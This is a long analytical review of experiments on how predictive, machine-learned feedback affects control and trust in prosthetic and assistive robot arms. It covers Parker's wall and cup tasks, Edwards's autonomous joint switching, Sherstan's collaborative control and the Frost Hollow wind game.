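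People who use physical machines usually don't separate unannounced movement from faulty movement when they describe their experiences. For the men with implanted electrodes, the great gain was being able to decide when the hand opened and closed. Some users of assistive robot arms complain of losing control when the software does too much. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) report in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that the US Army sent armed robots to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used them in the field because malfunctions had made them move unexpectedly. A warning before each stray movement would hardly have reassured the soldiers, because they needed robots that didn't make such movements at all.

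### Concealment or unreliability

The three men's experience is also good evidence for the simpler explanation. They used the implanted electrodes for control alone for at least a year, and in one case for about four, before the researchers turned on sensory feedback. They attributed their trust to the better control. One said he would now carry a glass of wine with the prosthesis, which he would never have done with electrodes on the skin. Two of the three saw little benefit in the feedback once it was turned on. Some participants in the experiments on contact warnings likewise blamed their difficulties on the control of the arm rather than its feedback.

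Better signals could still help. The feedback was reactive, stimulating a nerve more rapidly as the grip tightened, and it stopped after five seconds for safety. Two of the men had trouble telling a light grip from a firm one, and one of them felt the thumb's sensor in his middle finger. The other said he could already see when he was gripping something and would rather feel when he was losing his grip, which is closer to a warning than to a sense of touch. The interviews can't separate the effects of these changes, because only three men took part, they were looking back over several years, and two had also had nerves rerouted to give clearer control signals.

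Many of the people Jabban and colleagues interviewed expected feedback to increase their trust, but only if the feedback was highly reliable. One saw it as another thing that could go wrong. The interviewees were mostly describing what they expected from a system they had not tried, and the contrast with the implant users suggests treating those expectations cautiously.

Research on robots in general also links trust to reliability. Hancock and colleagues combined the results of 10 correlational and 11 experimental papers. In the correlational papers, trust was moderately associated with a robot's performance (r = 0.34), which included its reliability and its rates of failure and false alarms. Trust had almost no association with attributes such as the robot's personality or physical closeness (r = 0.03). In the experiments, changes in performance shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations,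 a figure based on only two experiments, compared with 0.47 for attributes. Nearly all the studies measured trust by asking people about it once, after a single interaction.

The analysis gave no separate estimate for transparency, so it can't show that transparency matters less than performance. A decade later, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021) updated the analysis, identifying several more factors that significantly influenced trust and keeping the broad division into the person, the robot and the context. The literature it covered included experiments on transparency. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, again found that experiments on robot performance were the most likely to improve trust. Forecasting research partly supports this finding. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, people's aversion to an AI forecaster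 disappeared as the past error they learned about became smaller.

Better results don't always produce more trust. The robot that learned when to ask for help got more done, but people did not trust it significantly more. In a study by Berger and colleagues, participants gave more weight to software with a larger average error because they could see it improving. How reliable a machine seems depends on which part of its record people see and whether they can make sense of its errors. The level of reliability below which trust falls steeply also depends on the system. Lee and See cite estimates of 90%, 70% and 60%.

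Disclosure may therefore work partly by helping people cope with unreliability. Lee and See describe a study in which pilots used an imperfect display that predicted aircraft paths. Knowing that the display was imperfect helped them adjust their trust and divide their attention sensibly between the prediction and the raw data. In another experiment, the brightness of each source of information indicated how reliable it was, and people gave the more reliable sources more weight. These studies come closest to varying how much is concealed, but participants learned how far to trust the information, not what a machine was about to do. Disclosure can also encourage over-reliance. Pilots were more inclined to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

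Neither the interviews with prosthesis users nor the forecasting experiments varied whether people could see a device's prediction before the device acted. The implant study changed the electrodes and later added touch. The forecasting studies changed how much of the record people saw, how the errors developed, or whether people could alter the output.

Even a test that used the same predictor for two groups and showed its predictions to only one might not isolate the effect of seeing them. People who see a wrong choice coming can prevent it, so they might trust the arm more because it makes fewer errors. The researchers could separate the two effects by adding a stage in which people see the predictions but can't intervene. If trust still differed between the groups when the errors were the same, hiding the predictions would be part of the cause.

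## Experiments that warned arm users of contact

Adam Parker and colleagues at the University of Alberta ran two experiments in which a device warned its user about unwanted contact. Both compared warnings based on a motor's current load with warnings based on a learned prediction of that load. In the first, five people steered a robot arm between two walls and did better with the predictive warnings. In the second, sixteen people moved soft cups with a robot hand, and the half who had predictive warnings crushed more cups than the other half. Even so, the people with predictive warnings forgave the missed warnings early on and noticed that the warnings improved.

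### Steering a robot arm blindfolded

*Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb* (Parker, Edwards and Pilarski, 2019) reports an experiment in which five able-bodied people took turns moving a robot arm from side to side with a thumb joystick. The arm was fixed to a mannequin, and its far end moved inside a box 27 centimetres square. Only the shoulder joint turned, always at the same speed, so participants could decide when to stop and turn back but not how fast to approach a wall. Each participant wore a sleeve with a small vibration motor over the shoulder.

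The motor in the arm's shoulder reported its load, a measure of how hard it was working, on a scale up to 1,024. The load rose when the arm pushed against a wall. Everyone did four five-minute tasks in the same order.

| Task | Sight and hearing | When the sleeve vibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Training | available | load above 650 |
| No feedback | blocked | never |
| Reactive feedback | blocked | load above 420 |
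| Predictive feedback | blocked | predicted load above 900 |

During training, participants pushed the arm against each wall until it flexed, and the software learned where the load would rise. The researchers then switched the learning off. For the other three tasks, participants wore a blindfold and listened to music loud enough to cover the sound of the arm tapping the box. They had to move the arm close to the left and right walls in turn without a hard collision.

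The vibration was either on or off, and it started when a signal passed its threshold, which was 420 for the load and 900 for the prediction. These thresholds are on different scales because the prediction is a discounted sum of the load over roughly the next 0.6 seconds. With the discount factor the researchers used, a steady load of only 72 gives a prediction of 900, so the predictive cue was much more sensitive than the reactive one. For example, if a push against the wall held the load at 600 for five steps, the prediction would pass 900 about 0.65 seconds before contact, ignoring the small load of ordinary movement. The reactive cue could start only once the arm was touching the wall, and the researchers could not lower its threshold because the noisier raw load would then have triggered it during ordinary movement.

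The average load was significantly lower with predictive feedback than with reactive feedback (p = 0.038) or no feedback (p = 0.031). An analysis of variance across the three tasks gave F(2, 8) = 16.4 and p = 0.001. Reactive feedback was not significantly better than no feedback, although a test with five people could easily miss a moderate benefit.

The difference came from how the arm moved. The shoulder had 32 positions, and the walls were near positions 13 and 21. With predictive feedback, the arm spent more time in the central positions, 15 to 19, and the load was lower at positions 13, 20 and 21. Because the arm moved at a fixed speed, spending less time pressing against a wall left more time for crossing the box.

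*Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication*, an earlier account of the experiment, gives evidence that people did not keep the load down by turning back much too early. The arm visited all the positions between the walls about equally often, and the researchers saw it touch the walls lightly, with little or no visible bending.

Without feedback, some participants drifted toward one side of the box. With reactive feedback they hit both walls about equally often, and the arm bent noticeably each time. The vibration seems to have shown them where the walls were without helping them stop in time.

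The fixed order of the tasks weakens the comparison. Predictive feedback always came last, after ten minutes of blindfolded practice. In the reactive task just before it, participants had also received five minutes of information about where the walls were. Performance did not improve significantly between the no-feedback and reactive tasks, so practice is less likely to explain the whole effect. But reversing the order for some participants would have been a much better safeguard.

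### Moving cups without crushing them

For his doctoral thesis, *Learning to Partner* (2024), Parker designed a task closer to everyday prosthesis use and let the system keep learning while people did it. Sixteen people wore a brace that held one wrist still and placed a robot hand beside their own. Sensors on the forearm picked up their muscle signals, which opened and closed the robot hand. The participants ranged in age from 18 to past retirement age and included a baker, a librarian and a forklift operator. None had a limb difference or had controlled a device with muscle signals before.

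Participants had to move a flexible cup across a table without crushing it. Parker printed three cups of the same shape but different stiffness. The software counted a cup as crushed when the load on the hand's motor passed 75% of its range, and played a sound to tell the participant. The cup then sprang back into shape. Because the limit was the same for all three cups, the stiffest was the easiest to "crush", as the load reached the limit when the cup had barely changed shape.

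Each person moved each cup 30 times, starting with the stiffest. On one move in five, an experimenter asked them to crush the cup deliberately, so that both they and the software would encounter a crush. In the first block of 90 moves, the only grip-related sound was the crush sound. After an interview, everyone did a second block with an added warning sound. For eight people, selected at random, the warning played when the load passed 50% of its range, which Parker calls direct feedback. For the other eight, it played when the predicted load passed the same level.

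The prediction started at the value for an unloaded hand, so nobody in the predictive group got a warning before their first few crushes. The software then corrected the prediction by temporal-difference learning, using the hand's position, speed and load, and in most cases soon began to give warnings.

In the first block, the two groups crushed cups about equally often. The number of crushed cups then fell sharply in the group that got direct warnings and much less in the group that got predictive warnings, which Parker elsewhere describes as no better than no warning. The advantage of direct warnings may have been even larger than the counts suggest, because one person in the direct group crushed cups on purpose to find out when the warning came and whether it was changing, and crushed noticeably more than the rest of the group. The statistical tests in the thesis cover timing and gaze,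 but not the crush counts.

The direct group was also significantly faster in every phase of the movement that Parker compared. The predictive group took more seconds to grasp and release the cup, but these actions took up a smaller percentage of its time, which Parker reads as a sign of somewhat greater confidence. The percentages were lower only because the group was slower still in the rest of the movement.

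Parker also used an eye tracker and ten motion-capture cameras to look for signs of confidence in people's eye movements. People using their own hand usually look at an object before the hand gets there, so someone who trusts a prosthetic hand might do the same instead of watching the hand. Before picking up a cup, the predictive group looked at it earlier than the direct group did, except with the stiffest cup, which they looked at later. They also looked earlier at the place where they would put the cup down, except with the softest cup. Compared with its own first block, the predictive group looked away sooner while releasing the cup, though this was significant only for the stiffest cup and for all cups combined. The direct group showed no such significant change.

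These differences are weak evidence that the warnings made people more confident. As Parker points out, the warnings could not affect anyone until the hand had gripped the cup, so they probably don't explain why people looked at it earlier while reaching. The gaze results also come from a few of the 62 measures the team calculated, and their direction changed from one cup to another. Some small differences may also have been wrongly counted as significant. The thesis describes averaging results across people before comparing the groups, and if the tests then treated each cup movement as a separate case, they ignored how much the eight people in each group differed.

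### Being informed and being in charge

An interview of about ten minutes followed each block. One researcher, who had already studied the measurements, grouped what people said into three themes.

The first theme was the difference between getting feedback and having control. Participants kept talking about control, although the team had told them several times that the study was about feedback. One person became annoyed when the hand crushed a cup they were trying to put down, and described urging it to "let go". People blamed the hand for failures like this, but generally not for a missing warning. They spoke of the warning sound as part of their surroundings, not as something the hand did.

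A warning about contact is of limited use to someone who can't get the hand to open. Parker suggests that many of these beginners might have gained more from feedback about their muscle signals than from a warning about the cup. This feedback might have become annoying once they had learned how their muscles moved the hand. Dawson and colleagues also recommend balancing information about the controller with information about the task, to avoid adding to the user's mental effort.

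The second theme was that people used the sounds to learn. They tried to stop closing the hand just before the warning would play, instead of waiting to hear it. They combined the sounds with the shape of the cup, the opening of the hand and the feeling in their own muscles. A warning can therefore improve a person's internal model of the hand and help on later grasps, even when it comes too late for the current one.

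The third theme was how people understood the predictive warnings. Parker had expected people to become suspicious, at best, when a promised warning failed to come. Participants noticed the early failures but typically moved past them, and they talked about the warnings becoming more consistent. One said the system "took a bit to get dialled in". Another had found the warnings confusing at first and then overbearing, but became more positive when the interviewer revealed that the software had been learning. Parker acknowledges that the interviewer's question, whether it would be fair to say that the participant appreciated the adaptation, was leading.

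Before the second block, the experimenter told all participants that the warning might come directly from the sensor or from a machine-learned prediction, without saying which. Because the warning seemed inconsistent, most people in the direct group guessed that theirs was learned, though without much confidence. One said it "felt like it fluctuated a little bit". People in the predictive group also tended to guess that theirs was learned, and were more confident.

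The rule behind the direct warnings never changed, so people were wrong to think the warnings adapted. The change of cups may have contributed, because a stiff cup reaches the warning level with little visible bending and a soft cup only after much more. The warning would therefore seem to come earlier with a stiff cup. People in the direct group could also see the hand having difficulty and may have blamed this on the timing of the warnings.

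Both groups had the same instructions, so the suggestion that the software might be learning can't by itself explain why only one group talked about improvement. But the direct warnings worked from the start, so people who received them had no improvement to see. The comparison resembles the call-centre experiment by Berger and colleagues, in which people gave more weight to software when they could see its errors shrinking. In that experiment the improving adviser ended up as accurate as the steady one, whereas the predictive warnings in the cup task did worse overall.

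People's accounts sometimes contradicted the recordings. One person in the direct group, who had trouble controlling the hand, did not think they had ever had a warning without a crush. The software recorded 13 warnings and six crushes, so at least seven warnings came without one. Another person thought the hand's speed had changed in the second block, but neither the settings nor the recorded movements supported this. Parker suggests that the added sound changed how long the movement felt. Designers therefore need measurements to judge whether a warning works and people's impressions to judge what it is like to use.

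An article from the University of Alberta, *Can you really collaborate with a robot?* (2024), reports that users liked the predictive arm better even though it guided them less well. But the thesis finds little to suggest that people felt more positive toward the device itself, though it notes a positive tone when they talked about the signals improving. Parker did not measure trust, and in the article he isn't ready to call the relationship one of trust.

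### Why the results differ

The two experiments disagree partly because a cue based on the current load could warn of harm in the cup task but not in the wall task. In the wall task, the harm was the collision itself, so the reactive cue came too late to prevent it. In the cup task, the direct warning came at 50% of the load range and the crush at 75%. A tightening grip passes the first level before it reaches the second, so even a sensor reading without any learning could warn of a crush. The load on an arm moving through empty space doesn't build up before the arm hits a wall, so prediction is more useful there.

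In the cup task, the predictive warning also lost the advantage of coming earlier. Parker had expected earlier warnings to make up for the ones the software missed while it was learning. But he notes in his description of the method that the predictions, as he had set them up, gave people no extra information about time. The software scaled each prediction to the same range as the load, which made it a weighted average of the load over the next few moments. A brief squeeze raises this average less than it raises the load itself, and the average falls further if the person lets go when they hear the warning. Using the same threshold for both signals can therefore put the predictive one at a disadvantage.

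If that rule is applied to the wall task, a reactive threshold of 420 corresponds to a prediction of 5,250. The highest prediction in the experiment was 3,857.5, so the sleeve would never have vibrated in the predictive task. Parker and colleagues got their positive result with a threshold less than a fifth as high. The choice of threshold may therefore explain more of the disagreement than any general advantage or disadvantage of learned predictions.

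Learning time probably also explains part of the gap between the two tasks. In the wall task, participants spent five minutes deliberately causing collisions before the researchers began measuring their performance with the cues. The cup task's results included the software's early failures. Most of the predictions became useful quickly, so these failures may not explain the whole gap. Counting only the later moves with each cup, or training the software beforehand, would show how large their effect was.

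Another difference is that people could see and hear what they were doing in the cup task. Added feedback often gives mixed results in prosthesis research, and Sensinger and Dosen (2020) attribute much of the difficulty to the complicated ways it interacts with other feedback and with the rest of motor control. *The clinical relevance of advanced artificial feedback* (2018) proposes that artificial feedback is useful only when a task is complex enough, because people can do simple, repetitive tasks from memory.

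The timing of the cues fits the results better than sight does. Sight could explain why the predictive warnings helped so little, since people could watch a soft cup bend, but it doesn't explain the reversal. If sight made warnings unnecessary, direct warnings should also have helped little, but they greatly reduced the number of crushes. Reactive feedback also did not significantly help the blindfolded participants, who most needed information.

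The form of the signal is also an unlikely explanation. One experiment used vibration and the other used sound, but each used the same form for both kinds of feedback, and all the cues were on-off. Neither experiment let users feel or hear the raw prediction rise.

In the wall task, each participant tried every kind of feedback, which removed differences between people from the comparison, but participants had more practice by the time they used the predictive cue. In the cup task, both groups had equal practice, but each had only eight people, so a few who were unusually good or bad at controlling the hand could have affected the results. This is less of a concern for crushes than for gaze and speed, because the groups had similar crush counts in the first block.

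A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds until the two kinds of warning came equally early on average. If people then did equally well with both, the benefit of prediction would be the extra time it can give. If they still did worse with predictive warnings, the remaining difference might come from mistaken predictions or from having to adapt to a changing signal. In tasks like the wall task, where no reactive cue can come early enough, prediction would keep an advantage even after this adjustment.

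Both experiments compare kinds of feedback, but neither compares a device that hides its predictions with one that shows them. The closest case is the no-feedback part of the wall task, in which the software had already learned where the walls were but gave the participant no cue. Even there, the software never used what it had learned to move the arm, so people had no unexplained movements to distrust. The experiment therefore tested how useful a warning is in practice, not how hiding predictions affects trust.

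The results may also differ for people who live with a prosthesis. They would have more practice, and Parker expects them to find an adapting signal less novel. He thinks that over a longer trial the predictive warnings would have to prevent at least as many crushes as the direct ones, because people would soon lose interest in watching a device improve if it still performed badly. He wrote the cup study for submission to *Nature Human Behaviour* and listed it in 2024 as in preparation. Neither a journal version nor a longer trial with people who have a limb difference seems to have appeared since.

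According to the University of Alberta article, Parker's next idea is to replace the warning sounds with something like body language. The arm might become harder to move when danger is ahead. This resistance would warn users but also take away some of their control, and the interviews suggest that people mind losing control much more than they mind a missing sound.

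## Warning the user before the arm switches joints by itself

In the contact experiments, the learned predictions never moved the arm. Edwards and colleagues let a prediction change which joint the user controlled. In some trials a vibration announced the change, and in others the user got no warning. Among the experiments on prosthetic arms, theirs comes closest to testing the same prediction both hidden and shown, but only one person took part in the comparison.

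### From a reordered list to an automatic switch

Heerschop, van der Sluis and Bongers (2021), in *Transfer of mode switching performance*, note that researchers have hardly studied how people learn the muscle signals for switching. Adaptive switching reduces the number of these signals. The experimental arm had five joints (shoulder, elbow, two at the wrist, and hand). For each joint, the software predicted, over a horizon of about half a second, a signal that was 1 while the joint was moving and 0 otherwise. Twenty times a second, it sorted the joints by these predictions and put the one that had moved most recently at the bottom.

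Even with a perfect list, the user has to send one signal to switch joints. Autonomous switching can remove that signal, but the software then also has to predict when the user wants to switch. Suppose the user has swung the shoulder to the right, stopped, and is about to close the hand. The software has to predict whether, if the arm switched right now, the user would move the new joint or switch back to the shoulder.

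The signal for this prediction is 1 for a single step if the user ends up moving a different joint from the one they started with, and stays at 0 if they return to the original joint. The discount factor is 1 while a switch is under way, so a slow choice counts as much as a quick one. The prediction therefore estimates the probability that the user will accept a switch. When it passes 0.3, the arm switches to the joint at the top of the list if the arm is still and the user hasn't already started switching.

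Learning to predict what follows a switch requires an off-policy method, because users switch only occasionally and the time they spend moving joints provides little information about switching. The software estimates what would happen if the user always switched, weighting each step of the data by how well the user's behaviour matches that policy. Edwards and colleagues set the weight to 1 from the start of a switch until the user moves the chosen joint, and to 0 at all other times. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can become unstable on such data, so they used a variant with a second set of learned weights that corrects the updates.

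*Adaptive and Autonomous Switching* (Edwards, 2016), a master's thesis that includes this work, describes a simpler method in which the software predicted the switching signal and counted the arm's automatic switches as part of it. Each automatic switch raised the prediction that had caused it, so the predictions kept rising and the user could not correct them. The wall task had the opposite problem, because a successful warning erased the prediction that had triggered it.

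With the off-policy method, the user teaches the arm just by using it. Moving the new joint counts as acceptance and raises the prediction for that situation, while switching back lowers it. A threshold of 0.3 for automatic switching is less risky than it sounds, because the estimate starts at zero and, with the settings in the paper, each outcome moves it only about a tenth of the way toward 1 or 0. A prediction of 0.3 therefore doesn't have to mean that the user would reject the switch seven times out of ten. If the user always switches from shoulder to hand at the same spot, the prediction rises to 0.10, 0.19, 0.27 and then 0.34, so the arm starts switching by itself only after the user has made the same switch four times.

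Edwards and colleagues tested this learning with one experienced, able-bodied operator, who used a game controller instead of muscle signals. The operator opened and closed the hand on the left, swung the shoulder to the right, opened and closed the hand there, and swung back. The arm made its first automatic switch after about 70 seconds, and on each side the prediction took four visits to pass the threshold. The operator then stopped using the hand on the right. The arm kept switching to the hand there, and the operator switched back each time. After three corrections, the prediction fell below the threshold and the automatic switches on the right stopped, while those on the left continued.

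Three corrections is fewer than expected from the simple arithmetic above, and the paper shows only this one run. Corrections can also be laborious because the list puts the last-moved joint at the bottom. A user who wants to keep moving the shoulder after an unwanted switch may have to step through the other four joints to get back to it.

### The same arm with and without a vibration

A different able-bodied participant tested the control methods using muscle signals. Signals from electrodes over the wrist muscles of one forearm moved the selected joint, and signals from the other forearm triggered a switch. The participant opened the hand at one end of the shoulder's range, swung the shoulder across, closed the hand, and repeated this for three minutes. He did this with a fixed list, with adaptive switching, with adaptive plus autonomous switching without a warning, and with the same combination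 plus a vibration on the forearm that followed the prediction. After an explanation of each method and five minutes of practice, he completed four rounds of all four methods.

The paper shows one round in detail and describes it as representative. With the fixed list, the participant often needed four switches to reach a joint, which typically took more than four seconds. With adaptive switching, he soon needed only one switch, which often took two seconds or less. When Edwards and colleagues added autonomous switching, the arm switched by itself only once in three minutes without a warning, compared with 12 times with the vibration.

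Over the four rounds, autonomous switching with the vibration required fewer manual switches on average than adaptive switching alone, but the average time spent switching was about the same. The paper gives these averages only as bar charts. It calls the reduction in manual switches significant but reports no statistical test.

The arm, the person, the task, the learning method and the threshold were the same with and without the vibration. A sound named the newly selected joint after every switch, so without the vibration the participant still learned what the arm had done, but only afterwards. Edwards and colleagues say he made more switching errors without the vibration, often because he was unsure whether the arm was about to switch. For example, if he triggered a switch just after the arm had made one, control would skip the hand and go to the next joint.

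Uncertainty also helps explain the difference between one automatic switch and 12. The arm could switch only while it was still and before the user triggered a switch himself. A user who feels the vibration has a reason to wait, which gives the arm time to act. Without it, he may switch by hand first. The count therefore partly measures the participant's willingness to wait. The comparison held the learning method fixed, but his behaviour supplied the training data, so the vibration may also have changed the predictions.

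The vibration indicated the strength of the prediction that the participant would accept a switch, but not which joint would come next. Because the prediction had no discounting during a switch, it didn't count down to the moment of switching as a forecast of contact does. It depended mainly on where the arm was and on what had happened there before. The participant may therefore have used the vibration mainly as a sign that he had reached a place where the arm had learned to switch. The paper doesn't report how long before each switch he could feel the vibration.

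He also said that he needed the vibration less once the arm switched consistently, because he could anticipate the switches himself. If so, the vibration was most useful while he was still learning how the arm behaved. It might become useful again whenever the task changed and the arm began to unlearn.

With only one participant, these results show that a warning can make a large difference to someone, but not how often it would or how large the typical effect is. Four rounds are also too few to test the effect convincingly in this one person. Even if vibration made no difference, it would come out ahead in all four by chance one time in 16. The methods always followed the same sequence, and only the starting point varied. If that sequence was the order in which the paper lists the methods, most of the trials with vibration came straight after those without it, so the participant had just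 had three more minutes of practice.

One-person studies can be more rigorous than this. Nowak, Bongers and colleagues (2023) used a formal single-case experimental design in *Simultaneous assessment and training of an upper-limb amputee*. To test the vibration this way, researchers could turn it on and off many times in random order, freeze the predictions during the measured trials, and then repeat the test with other people.

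### Experience, surprise and trust

Edwards also tested adaptive switching without any automatic switches. In a simple task like the ones above, a person with an above-elbow amputation and an able-bodied person each saved about 20 seconds of switching per three-minute trial. In a harder task, three able-bodied people used muscle signals to move five balls over a divider, five times per trial. They did three trials with each kind of list, and the table gives the averages.

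| User | List | Switches | Minutes spent switching | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | fixed | 463 | 6.5 | 13.4 |
| Experienced | adaptive | 337 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| First novice | fixed | 528 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| First novice | adaptive | 359 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Second novice | fixed | 503 | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| Second novice | adaptive | 369 | 10.5 | 14.2 |

All three people made 27 to 32% fewer switches with the adaptive list, but the second novice saved almost no time. Edwards saw the novices hesitate after a switch before moving the joint, and one said he was checking whether the arm had selected the right one. The experienced user reported more trust in the arm's selections. A voice named each joint as it came up, but nobody could see the predictions or the new order of the list beforehand. A preview of the next joint might have let the novices check it while still moving the previous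 one, although Edwards did not test this.

Edwards then added autonomous switching to the ball task, again with three able-bodied people. Everyone received the vibration, so the study had no condition without it, and participants tried each method only once. One participant soon needed fewer manual switches than with the adaptive list, in some rounds fewer than the 35 that even a perfect list would require. Another needed just as many manual switches, and made more in total when the automatic ones were included. The third, an expert who was also the experimenter, often needed fewer than five manual switches per round but finished no faster than with the adaptive list. Participants often lost time waiting for a switch they expected.

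Both other participants said the arm sometimes switched unexpectedly, even with the vibration. This often happened when they stopped near a ball to adjust the arm's position. The software had learned that a stop there usually preceded a change of joint, and without a camera, it could not tell whether the ball was still there or whether the user was only adjusting the arm. Its learning rule probably made this worse. The software learned only from switches, so when a user paused and then carried on with the same joint, the pause didn't count as evidence against switching.

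Users could also reinforce a wrong switch by accident. If the arm switched just as they started to move again, they moved the new joint before they noticed, and the software counted this as acceptance. Edwards suggests a short delay after each automatic switch, during which movement wouldn't count as acceptance or the arm wouldn't move at all. Other proposals include a camera, a measure of how variable the switching signal has been, and lights in the joints to show which one will come next, which the vibration didn't indicate.

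The evidence on trust consists of participants' remarks and observations of their behaviour, as Edwards did not use a questionnaire or rating scale to measure it. For example, after carrying a ball across the divider with the adaptive list, users would switch to the hand and open it at once, without waiting for the voice to confirm the selection. With autonomous switching, the experienced user, who seems to have been the experimenter, often moved the next joint before hearing the sound that announced the switch.

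Edwards takes this behaviour as a sign of trust, but it is more direct evidence of reliance. Someone who had memorised a fixed list would also act before the voice finished, even if they didn't trust the arm. Edwards doesn't count how often people moved early or compare this with what they said about trust. A user who moves without waiting for confirmation is also more likely to teach the arm a wrong switch.

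The experts had also adapted to the learning software. They repeated movements consistently, which helped it recognise situations, and they tended to accept the first joint it offered even when they would have chosen another. Their results therefore reflect knowledge of how the software learns, and Edwards is unsure whether less experienced users would do the same. A cue may have to teach newcomers some of what these experts already knew.

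### Moving a second joint alongside the user

In *Towards Prosthetic Arms as Wearable Intelligent Robots*, Sherstan (2015) used predictions to move the arm. The user controls one joint, and the software moves another toward the angle it predicts that joint will have in about two-thirds of a second. At each step, the second joint covers a small fraction of the distance to that angle. It moves only while the user is moving their own joint, and it holds still for half a second after each change of joint so the user can make a correction. Sherstan calls this collaborative control. It allows diagonal movements, which a user can't make by controlling one joint at a time.

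Here too, the software's actions affect its predictions, because the second joint follows the predicted path and the software then learns from the path the joint took. Sherstan limited this feedback by keeping each movement toward the prediction small.

In a first experiment, an operator used a joystick to steer the shoulder and elbow through a series of target positions while watching a screen. A black circle showed the current joint angles and a yellow circle showed the predicted ones, so the operator could always see the raw prediction. But Sherstan used this task to study how the controller behaved, and ran no trials with the yellow circle hidden.

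In the second experiment, Sherstan was the only participant and used muscle signals to guide a metal rod through an angled wire maze. Sherstan did 30 circuits with ordinary control, then 53 with collaborative control. The average circuit time fell from 32.3 to 26.3 seconds, and the average number of joint changes fell from 15.1 to 7.83. Each circuit included ten seconds of required waiting, so the remaining time fell by about 27%. The rod still often hit the walls, but there was no penalty for this. Ordinary control came first, so practice could have contributed to the improvement. Sherstan rules this out because of earlier experience with the system and the task, but alternating the two methods would have been a better check.

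For the maze, the thesis describes only sounds: a voice that named the joint after each switch, and tones when the rod touched a barrier and when the waiting time was over. It doesn't mention displaying the prediction. Sherstan sometimes lost track of which joint was under manual control. With ordinary control, the user can see this from which joint is moving, but not when both joints move together. Sherstan often switched joints unnecessarily when trying to make a correction.

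Sherstan suggests giving continuous feedback instead of announcing each change. To prevent this confusion, the feedback would only have to show which joint the user controls now, not where the other joint is heading. Sherstan also warns that people with an amputation may find it hard to accept movements they don't feel they started. A display might not remove this concern about losing control.

A more recent assistive arm has a continuous display of this kind. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to predict what each direction of a joystick should do next, such as moving the arm forward or closing the gripper. The arm changes the joystick's functions when the user pauses for 1.5 seconds, and a screen always shows the current ones. Users therefore need no warning signal to learn when a change will come, but they find out what it is only after it has happened.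 They correct a wrong function with a button, and a language model turns the corrections into written rules for later predictions.

Ten people aged 21 to 25 used the arm to pour water and to put a book on a shelf, three times each. Between the first and third attempts, the average number of manual changes fell from 7.5 to 3.9 for pouring and from 6.3 to 3.3 for the book. On the third attempt, people needed 45% fewer manual changes for pouring and 60% fewer for the book than with a version that didn't learn from corrections, so practice alone doesn't explain the drop. Tao and colleagues did not analyse how long the tasks took. Participants most often chose the learning version as the method they preferred and as the one where they could most easily understand when and why the functions changed. Every method used the same screen, so this preference can't be an effect of the display. The study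 doesn't test whether a warning before each change would have helped.

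## Trust in a partner that is still learning

A device that learns during use performs worst when its user first tries it, which is also when the user forms an opinion of it. Someone who feels ten late warnings in the first half hour has good reason to ignore the eleventh, and may still be ignoring the warnings a day later, when they have become reliable. A user can also trust the device too soon, after two or three warnings that happen to be right.

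Users can judge fairly well from past performance what an unchanging device will do next, but a learning device has usually become better than its past performance suggests, and users can't tell by how much.

### Dodging a cold wind

In Frost Hollow, the virtual-reality wind game that Brenneis and colleagues built, this process takes a few minutes. The player stands on a small warm spot while a heat gauge fills, which takes about 27 seconds, and then banks a point by raising a hand controller overhead. At intervals an icy wind blows for four seconds. A fifth of a second of wind empties the gauge if the player is within a metre of the centre, but banked points are safe. The calm between gusts never lasts longer than 22 seconds, so the player has to step away and come back at least once for every point.

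Nothing in the scene showed that a gust was coming, so the player had to count. Birdsong and a background noise that rose and fell every seven seconds made counting harder. In some trials the gusts came at a fixed interval. In drifting trials, each calm period was up to two seconds longer or shorter than the one before, and in random trials it lasted from 12 to 22 seconds. The software started from scratch in every trial and predicted the wind from the time since the last gust. When the prediction passed a threshold, the right-hand controller vibrated, an example of Pavlovian signalling.

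The researchers compared two versions of the software, which differed only in how they divided the time since the last gust. The fine version (a "bit cascade") used equal slots of half a second. The coarse version (a "tile-coded trace") used slots that grew longer as the calm went on. The software learns a separate weight for each slot, so the fine version must learn eight weights to cover a four-second gust, whereas one long slot can cover much of it. The coarse version therefore learned faster, but the fine version's predictions were eventually more accurate.

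A cue counted as useful if it left the player enough time to walk out of danger, assuming they reacted instantly. When gusts came at a fixed interval, the coarse version gave reliably useful cues after the second gust, and the fine version only after about the sixth or seventh. With a gust every 20 seconds, the coarse version took about 40 seconds to reach that point, and the fine version took more than two minutes of a five-minute trial.

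The only player was a 40-year-old man on the research team, because the pandemic prevented the team from recruiting anyone else. He did ten sessions of nine trials, each session covering all three kinds of timing with the fine version, the coarse version and no cues. His colleagues hid the order of the trials from him and analysed the data without him, but he knew in detail how both versions worked. The trials without cues were also easy to recognise, and they always came together at the start or end of a session, when he may have been fresher or more tired. The comparison between the two versions is therefore more trustworthy than the comparison with no cues.

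| Timing of the wind | Points | Time spent in the wind | Time spent gaining heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no significant difference | less with either version than with no cues | no significant difference |
| Drifting | no significant difference | no significant difference | less with the coarse version than with the fine one |
| Random | no significant difference | less with the coarse version than with the fine one or no cues | less with the coarse version than with the fine one |

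Points are only a rough measure of performance in this game. With a gust every 20 seconds, a five-minute trial has 240 seconds of calm, enough for nine points at most, so a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed over ten trials. In the random trials, the player's results with the coarse version look like those of a more cautious person. The wind caught him less, but he also spent less time on the warm spot, and he scored about the same.

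Caution is sensible when timing is random. A cue early enough for a 12-second calm comes ten seconds too early for a 22-second calm, and learning cannot remove this uncertainty.

### Racing the wind and checking the count

Sometimes the player felt the vibration, saw that the gauge was almost full and stayed to bank the point before the wind arrived, instead of treating the cue as a signal to leave. He called this "racing the pulse". If he had left, he would have kept his heat and could have finished filling the gauge after the gust. By staying, he saved a second or two but risked losing nearly 27 seconds' worth of heat, so the gamble made sense only if he was confident about how much time the cue gave him.

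He also found a use for cues that came too late. When the vibration started just before the wind, he had already left on his own count, but he could compare the count with the cue and adjust it for the next gust. He described using such a cue "as a checksum". This may explain why, in the fixed trials, the wind caught him less with the fine version than without cues, even though he relied on his own timing.

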